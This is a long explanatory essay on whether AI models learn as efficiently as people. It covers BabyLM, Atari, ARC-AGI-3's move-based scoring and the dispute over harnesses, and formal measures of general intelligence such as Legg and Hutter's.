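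The ratio varies between models. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on another Chinese model, gives a training total of 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 230,000 times the child's total. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) put a child's exposure at up to 100 million words and said that language models typically needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Even against that higher figure for children, V4-Pro used 250,000 times as much, so the gap has grown as developers have improved models by training them on more text.

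However, V4-Pro can write software and discuss tax law, which no five-year-old can do. The ratio is based on how much text DeepSeek used, but a model might need far less just to match a child's grammar.

### Models trained on child-sized data

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They may repeat the text, but since 2025 the model may process no more than a billion words in total, counting repeats, or 100 million in the smaller track (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

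The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a point if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people agree with the official answers nearly 90% of the time, and their pooled judgments agree 96% of the time. The best scores Bazin and colleagues found were 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86% for one trained on 100 million.

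Learning grammar doesn't seem to require trillions of words. Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta that was trained on more than a trillion words. Bazin and colleagues add that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words.

Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. On a test of the constructions that linguists argue about most, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and it was barely above chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions. These results bear on Noam Chomsky's long-disputed argument that children hear too little speech to work out grammar without some inborn knowledge of it. Some researchers say language models disprove this, since nobody builds grammar into them. Bazin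 and colleagues reply that models can't disprove an argument about learning from little data if they need far more data than a child gets, though the models' failure doesn't prove Chomsky right either.

Models also lack much of a child's knowledge of the world. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the smaller track's 2026 results. They scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would get 37.5%, and between 17% and 29% on tracking objects that moved between boxes. In the larger track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.54% on a test of elementary world knowledge, where guessing would get about 50%. That was the highest score at the time.

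Unlike a child, who has seen thousands of objects put into boxes, these models have only been trained on text about it. But adding pictures to the training data hasn't helped much so far. The 2025 challenge had a track for models trained on text and images, and its only entry did worse than the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may have been partly responsible.

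Progress has also been slow. In 2025 no entry in the main 100-million-word track beat the organisers' version of the previous year's winning design. In September 2026 the leading entry in the smaller track had an overall score of 42.25, and the best entry from another team had 41.80. The overall score averages nine different measures, including how well the probability a model assigns to each word predicts how long people take to read it, so a score of 42 doesn't mean that a model is 42% of the way to human ability.

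Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system built at Zhejiang University, designed that entry. One of its ideas was to hide nearby clues in the training text. If a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often guess the next words from phrases it has seen before, without learning to follow where the key went. Hiding the nearby clues forces the model to use the earlier sentence. But a system that can do such research presumably relies on a language model trained on a very large amount of text. Some of the small model's efficiency may have come from that training, which isn't counted toward the 10-million-word limit.

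The same question about built-in knowledge applies to a hobbyist's project, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. mvakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand of Chollet's puzzles, and it solved 44% of a public test set. Without a built-in way to represent the puzzles as grids, the model scored 24%.

### Atari

Video games show how quickly researchers can close the gap. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play, while the professional tester who provided the human baseline had about two hours. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which also got about two hours per game. Across 26 games, its median score was 109% of the human baseline.

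EfficientZero needed about one five-hundredth as much experience as DQN. It learned to predict what each move would do, so it could try out moves in its own simulation as well as in the real game. This took a lot of computing, but Atari researchers count only real play as experience.

People learn these games quickly partly because they recognise ladders, keys and monsters. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects looked unfamiliar, and the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. EfficientZero started with none of this knowledge, so by Chollet's definition its result is more impressive than matching people's hours of play suggests. But it learned each new game from scratch, while the tester could draw on experience from earlier games.

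### What counts as experience

The result of the comparison depends heavily on what counts as experience. The first three rows below compare a child with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the last compares an adult with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| What counts | Person | Machine | Who needed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 million by age five | 25 trillion | The person, by 500,000 times |
| Everything that reaches the eyes | 1,150 trillion bytes by age four | 130 trillion bytes | The machine, by about 9 times |
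| What people can consciously act on | 72 million bytes by age four | 130 trillion bytes | The person, by about 1.8 million times |
| Study materials for one new language | A grammar book, a word list and sample sentences | The same | Roughly a tie |

The second row uses an argument by Yann LeCun. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to far more data than any model's training text, counting each token as about four bytes. LeCun concludes that machines won't reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, not that children are slow learners.

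However, most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and Chollet's definition counts only information that is new and relevant to the task. Hours of looking at a bedroom ceiling contribute almost nothing to learning grammar. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so language, at least, doesn't depend on visual data. The third row uses a much lower figure, Zheng and Meister's estimate of about 10 bits a second, which may leave out unconscious learning. The two rows' estimates of the same child's experience differ by a factor of about 16 million.

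Evolution might count as earlier training. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals seem to learn quickly mostly because much of their ability is innate. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. On this view, training a model from scratch replaces both evolution and childhood learning, so comparing it with childhood learning alone is unfair.

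Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 million bytes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take about a thousand times as much space even at half a byte each. Chollet calls evolution an extremely low-bandwidth way of passing on information, since it can record only what affects survival and stays the same for many generations. Evolution could have prepared children to expect solid objects and to learn a language, but not English in particular.

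In Chollet's formula, evolution's contribution belongs in *P*, which measures the useful information evolution left behind, not how many animals died to produce it. If those deaths are counted for humans, they should be counted for machines too, because the people who designed the models and wrote their training text are products of evolution.

The last row covers learning within a single prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, a word list, and sample sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. By this measure, it learned a language as efficiently as a human adult, and much faster.

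But models need a lot of training before they can learn from a prompt like this. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't do it reliably, and cite research in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Counting experience only from the prompt onward moves all that training from *E* to *P*, so the total in Chollet's formula stays large. The human translator also had decades of experience, but had encountered far fewer words than Gemini. Someone who needs a Kalamang translator may reasonably ignore this prior experience, but judging which is the better learner requires counting it.

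### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important missing ability is *continual learning*, or getting better through experience after training has ended. In the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel describes using language models for routine podcast work, such as rewriting transcripts. They did a passable job but never improved with practice as an employee would. Patel compares the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil play once and then writing notes for the next, which would teach nobody to play however good the notes were.

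In the 2025 interview, Sutskever doubted that a machine has to know how to do every job before its release, since people learn most of what a job requires by doing it. On this view, a superintelligent machine might start out like a very bright teenager who can learn any job quickly.

Models in 2026 can learn on the job in a few limited ways. The simplest is to keep everything in the prompt. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro can handle a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. A young child hears that many in about four weeks, so a million tokens might be enough for a project but wouldn't be enough for a career. Patel accepts that models can become quite useful during a long session, but they lose what they have learned when it ends.

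A second way is to keep written records. Qiushi Engine worked on BabyLM in three stages, and its earlier findings changed what it tried next. Its later model scored 0.23 points higher than its first. Yang and colleagues describe this as a research process that improves itself. The gain was small, but it shows an AI system using what it learned earlier in a long project, which Patel's transcript tools could not do. Scientists also depend on notebooks, so the saxophone comparison seems to fit some jobs better than others.

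The third way is to keep training the model itself, but new training can damage old abilities. In small controlled tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a model could regain its old score on familiar examples and still be unable to apply the same skill to new names. A company that tested only the familiar examples would miss this. The leading BabyLM entry reduced the damage to old abilities by training the model to preserve its earlier predictions on ordinary text while it learned something new.

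This evidence means that the claim "models can't learn after training" now needs some qualification, though it doesn't show that a model can develop the judgment of a good employee by spending a year in an office.

### One training run, many users

A user might not care how a machine learned. Chollet acknowledges that there are other kinds of efficiency, including in time, energy and risk. AlphaZero played far more games than a human master but learned in far less time. Its 44 million games took about nine hours because it played many of them at once on thousands of chips. Its developers had little reason to economise on games that were so easy to generate.

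The stronger argument is that a machine needs to learn something only once. If a hundred million people use V4-Pro, its 25 trillion words of training come to 250,000 per user, about what a young child hears in nine days. Teaching a hundred million children to talk takes 50 million words each, or 5,000 trillion in total, 200 times as many as V4-Pro used. By this count the machine is the more efficient learner, and its advantage grows with every new user. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared this to having 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns.

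This is a good reason to prefer the machine for work that many people need, such as translating between major languages or checking common kinds of code. It is also a reason to doubt that learning efficiency is the only kind of superiority that matters. A machine that already knew everything about medicine would presumably satisfy its patients, but it would score poorly by Chollet's formula because it would have almost nothing left to learn.

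Copying doesn't help when the necessary experience doesn't exist yet or is useful to only one customer. A company's new assistant has to learn which suppliers always deliver late, and it can't copy that from another user's assistant. In the first week of a new disease outbreak, there may be only fifty patients in the world, and a developer can't buy data on more. A doctor who can learn from fifty cases could then be more useful than a machine that needs a thousand, even if the machine knows more about every other disease.

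## The ARC-AGI-3 test of efficiency on unfamiliar tasks

Most comparisons of learning efficiency rely on rough estimates, such as the number of words a child has heard by age five. ARC-AGI-3 is the fullest attempt so far to measure human and machine learning on one scale. It consists of 135 small video games invented for the test. Members of the public and AI models played them without any explanation, and the score depends on how many moves a player needs.

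The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded in 2024, released the games in March 2026. The best AI models scored under 1%. In September a model scored 99.9%, but the same model scored 62.7% when run with different software.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first version, from 2019, uses static puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Language models did very poorly on them at first. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit. A costlier run scored 87.5% using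 172 times as much computing.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes. In an early test, o3 scored about 3%. The foundation also runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 winning score as 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

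The foundation suspects that leading models improved partly through practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. Gemini had evidently trained on plenty of ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had memorised any answers, since the official test puzzles are secret.

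### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model's prompt includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't explain how to win. ARC Prize gave people the same information.

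In one public game, LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour, while a limited supply of energy runs down. Refuelling stations restore the energy, but each works only once. The player has to discover all these rules by experimenting. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

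The designers tried to avoid relying on knowledge that only some players would have. The games contain no words, numbers, pictures of keys or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to babies, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

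Of the games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test companies' models over the internet, so those games might leak. It keeps the last 55 for the contest.

### Why only moves count

Moves are a better unit than seconds or dollars for comparing a person with a model that runs on thousands of chips, because pressing a key is the same act for both. The foundation also argues that a move count reflects other kinds of efficiency. Each move provides some information, takes some time and risks losing the game, so a player who tries everything at random will use far more moves than one who quickly works out the rules. Thinking, running code and simulating the game don't count as moves.

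For each level that a machine completes, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the machine's number of moves. The level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. The formula in the foundation's April 2026 paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of about 132% (1.15²), although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current rules limit the score for a level to 115%.

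The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the machine completed. Real games have six to ten levels, but this example uses five. The baseline is 10 moves on every level, and the machine fails the last level.

| Level | Machine's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
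|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4 |

The machine scores 4/15, or about 27%, even though it completed four of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline on all four, it would have scored 10/15, or about 67%. A machine that completed every level but needed 41% more moves than the baseline on each would score only 50%.

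A machine can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, contrary to ARC Prize's description of the score, because extra credit on one level can make up for a poor result on another. If the machine in the example took 9 moves on each of the first four levels and 11 on the last, it would score 100% despite taking more moves than the baseline on the hardest level.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

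ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation got the baseline by inviting members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to complete it. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level.

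"Humans solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that anyone finished all 135 games or that most people finished most of the games they tried. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. People might have done better with more persistence. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, and the $5 payments gave people a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one.

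The baseline is also better than a typical person's performance. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of moves and uses the middle person's count, or the larger of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. People who got stuck earlier are left out. In the game SP80, only 2 of 12 players completed the last level, so the baseline there is the larger of those two players' move counts. The last levels also have the most weight in the score.

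The standard was stricter at launch, because the second-best player on each level set the baseline and scores were capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the present rules to 14 April. The foundation changed the rules after finding that a lucky early choice could decide who set the baseline. It says the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The forum commenter momom2 called the headline contrast between people at 100% and AI at under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. It was reasonable to keep only games that people can finish, since the purpose was to find things people can learn and machines can't. But the 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the figure for AI is an efficiency score. By OpenAI's estimate, people scored about 48% on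 efficiency, still far above AI's score of under 1%.

### From under 1% to 100%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score in the foundation's paper, 0.5%. A model that completes only the tutorial level of a six-level game, in as many moves as the human baseline, scores 1/21, or nearly 5%, for that game. So in most games, the models either failed the tutorial or took several times as many moves as people did.

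GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, and the foundation studied 160 of their attempts, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the foundation's findings. Sometimes a model noticed what one move did but didn't work out the general rule. Sometimes it mistook the game for a familiar one. It could also complete an early level without learning anything that helped with the next.

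Scores then rose very quickly. In the table, "standard" also covers the similar basic setup ARC Prize used before September. The *provider adapter* is a harness that uses the model maker's own system for managing memory.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
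| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which adds that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This must describe the runs with the provider adapter, since a model that efficient would score far more than the 62.7% Astra reached with the standard harness. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a logical shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

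The December figures are from Faisal's report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%.

Smaller systems improved too. Programs in the foundation's contest have to play hidden games offline within nine hours, on a single graphics processor. The winner of the contest's first milestone, at the end of June, scored 1.21, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026). Faisal reports that the eventual winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran a freely available model that kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any code worth reusing. The model's parameters didn't change during a game, so everything it learned about that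 game was in the files and the current prompt.

### The dispute over harnesses

At launch the foundation said it would test models without a harness for its official scores. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who had studied the games and written software to help. People at the testing centre had played the games without a briefing, and the foundation thought a machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same.

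The foundation had evidence that special preparation could produce misleading scores by making a model much better at some games without making it good at unfamiliar games in general. A team at Duke University had built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

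But some software has to decide what a model sees on each turn, so even the foundation's bare setup was a harness in the sense used here. OpenAI looked into that setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. A person in this position would forget their plan after every key press and have to work it out again from a list of moves.

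OpenAI changed two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised older parts of the record instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it identified the obstacle and showed that the model did better without it. The new settings also gave the model no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

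The foundation's objection to harnesses therefore applies much more to Duke's than to OpenAI's. Duke's unfairly gave the model strategies that people had to discover, whereas OpenAI's let it remember its earlier reasoning, as the people tested in San Francisco could.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses separately, and says that they measure different things. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, though it may penalise a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The provider adapter is better for comparing models with people, who also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. But the standard scores show that models still waste moves or get stuck when they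 have to rely on their own notes.

Independent developers went further with the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO harness had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write a program that predicts what each move will do. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a good plan, and then carries out the plan until a prediction fails. With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% and used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. It scored 58.7% in Anthropic's own coding software.

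An elaborate harness may matter less than these figures suggest. Rodionov tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two versions of a similar harness, and Sol scored about 99% with the one that used checked programs. But the simpler version required only a written description of the game, and with it Sol at maximum effort also completed every level, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. Both versions let Sol save files and run code. Despite its official score of 7.8%, Sol could evidently learn these games if it had somewhere to keep notes on them.

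Scores on public games are weaker evidence than scores on hidden ones, because developers can study the public games and newer models may have trained on them. Rodionov claims only that Sol has mastered the public set. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on that set just by replaying human moves. It has also given conflicting accounts of the set's difficulty. Its April paper says the public games are materially easier than the hidden ones, but its current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private set. Schema did well on two other collections of games, which makes it less likely that its method works only on ARC's.

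### What GPT-6 Astra surpassed

Using its maker's memory system, Astra completed nearly every level of a hidden set of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median person who completed that level. This is a stronger result than most claims of superhuman performance, because the test measures learning as well as skill. However, the comparison is based on the number of moves, which people had little reason to minimise.

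ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, regardless of how many moves they used. Someone who stopped to think for five minutes before each key press would have finished fewer games in 90 minutes and earned less. Trying a key is often the quickest way for a person to find out what it does. The scoring rules don't penalize a machine for thinking before it moves. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the harness examined 795 possible situations in its own simulation before choosing a 15-move route, without penalty. People who were paid to use as few moves as possible, and who had a day to think and a notebook, would presumably have set a harder baseline.

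Accounting for cost would also change the comparison. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The people tried about nine games in a session, so each attempt cost the foundation about $17. Even if only 42% of attempts succeed, that is about $40 per finished game. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost beside the score, but cost doesn't affect the score. If AI prices keep falling quickly, people may not remain cheaper for long.

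ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count training either. It counts only what happens after the game begins, although by Chollet's definition a learner's efficiency depends on everything relevant that it knew or experienced beforehand. The designers limited the advantage of previous knowledge by making the games unlike existing ones. But a developer could have trained a model on a million similar invented games, as the foundation believes developers did with the earlier puzzles. Such a model would resemble Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice. It would be good at learning new puzzle games, which is a real and fairly general ability, but it wouldn't necessarily be a better learner than the people it beat. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how much practice of this kind Astra had.

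The format of the games may have put machines at a disadvantage. People see a coloured picture, while a model in the official test receives the grid as text, with up to 4,096 numbers. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of LS20 in both formats. With the numbers, it used more than 200 moves and never reached the goal. With a picture, it reached the goal in 12 to 24 moves, compared with about 10 for people. This was a single trial on one level, but it suggests that some early attempts failed because the models could not make out the board. If the text format also put Astra at a disadvantage, Astra overcame it.

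The scoring also does not show how far the best machines are ahead of people. A machine gets the maximum score of 1.15 for a level once it uses about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, so one that uses half as many moves scores no higher. This cap suits a test of whether machines have caught up with people, but it makes ARC-AGI-3 a poor way to compare machines that already have.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It designs each version of its test around something that ordinary people learn easily and current machines don't, a gap it calls a "moving target". By this definition, a perfect score shows that one gap has closed, but it can't prove AGI, because the games are turn-based puzzles on a grid and cover only a small share of what people can learn. They don't involve conversation, physical skill or a job that takes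 months to learn.

This position is hard to refute, since the foundation can always look for another gap. It would become much less convincing if the designers searched hard and couldn't find one. That hasn't happened, and Faisal reports that they plan to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, early in 2027. But the gaps are closing faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's breakthrough, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before Astra's.

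## Generality as the benchmark

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn unfamiliar puzzle games in few moves. People can also learn to cook, argue a case in court and find their way around a new city. The standard of generality includes all of these abilities, so beating people at one of them is not enough. But someone has to choose which tasks to compare and how to combine the results, and those choices can change whether the model or people score higher overall.

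### Breadth and level

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Those models would attempt almost any task a user could describe, but they did most of them badly.

Breadth can mean what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. Suppose someone fills a phone with the best program for each of ten thousand tasks, plus one that picks the right program for each request. The phone could then do more things than any person. But it would be useless for a task outside that set, even one that a person might learn in an afternoon. Most people can't speak Finnish or mend a boiler, but we call them generally intelligent largely because they could learn.

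The best-known chart of AI breadth and performance is the grid in DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023). Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are for narrow and general systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online workers doing small tasks for a program |
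| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | An early program that moved toy blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

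The comparison is with *skilled* adults, so a translation program is compared with people who know both languages. A general system has to reach the threshold on most tasks. Since the grid has no list of tasks, two people could disagree about whether the same model is Competent.

The columns are also crude, because a system that could do all the paperwork in an office but couldn't understand a photograph would be neither narrow nor fully general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

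### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind (2026), divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

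Testers would give a machine many secret tasks for each of the ten faculties, and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of the sample the machine beats on each faculty. A machine below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A machine above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on any of them.

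Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (½ to the tenth power). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine with this profile would therefore be more consistently good than the great majority of educated adults.

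Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with imaginary systems. Researchers need better tests, especially of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, before they can score real systems properly.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

A more ambitious approach tries to do without people altogether. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

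*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent: a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions. Each *μ* is an environment, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the scale. The result *Υ* is the agent's universal intelligence.

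The weight, 2^(−*K*), halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. This keeps the infinite sum finite and reflects the common scientific preference for simple hypotheses.

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest and fails completely in the others, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

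| Environment | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the specialist would win by 0.6 to 0.54. In the actual formula, where each weight is a power of a half, a one-bit change in program length is enough to reverse the result. If the shortest program for B were 3 bits long instead of 2, the generalist's total would drop to 0.45.

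The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, a problem that also affects Chollet's formula. The lengths in two languages can differ only by a limited amount, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in the other. But a translator might easily take a thousand bits, and each bit can double or halve a weight. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, some choice of language gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

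Defenders can reply that these languages are contrived. A language built to describe chess in one bit, for example, would favour chess players. That is a good reason to insist on a simple language, but there are several simple languages, and nobody has shown that any one of them is right. Like Chollet's formula, the measure also cannot be calculated exactly.

When comparing two agents, the choice of weights matters only if each is better than the other at something, as is currently true of people and machines.

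Measures based on human abilities also need a weight for each ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensing and movement count for half and all other abilities for the other half. A system with no body that was perfect at everything else would score 0.5, but it could get full marks on a scale that left out physical skills.

### Whether people are general

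Yann LeCun thinks it is a mistake to treat people as the model of general intelligence. On a podcast in December 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. We are terrible at chess, for example, because we don't have the memory to search through many lines of play.

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that the human brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and that such a system could in principle learn anything computable. He also used the chess example to support his own view, pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented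 chess, science and the jumbo jet.

The point about Turing machines is weaker than it looks, because a home computer from 1982 with an unlimited supply of disks is also roughly a Turing machine. It could run the best AI model of 2026, extremely slowly, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Being able to run any program is different from being able to learn what the program does. The jumbo jet is better evidence because it shows what people have learned to do without having evolved for it.

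LeCun and three co-authors replied at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems, whatever they might do with unlimited resources. In their view, we feel general because we don't notice the problems we can't handle. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

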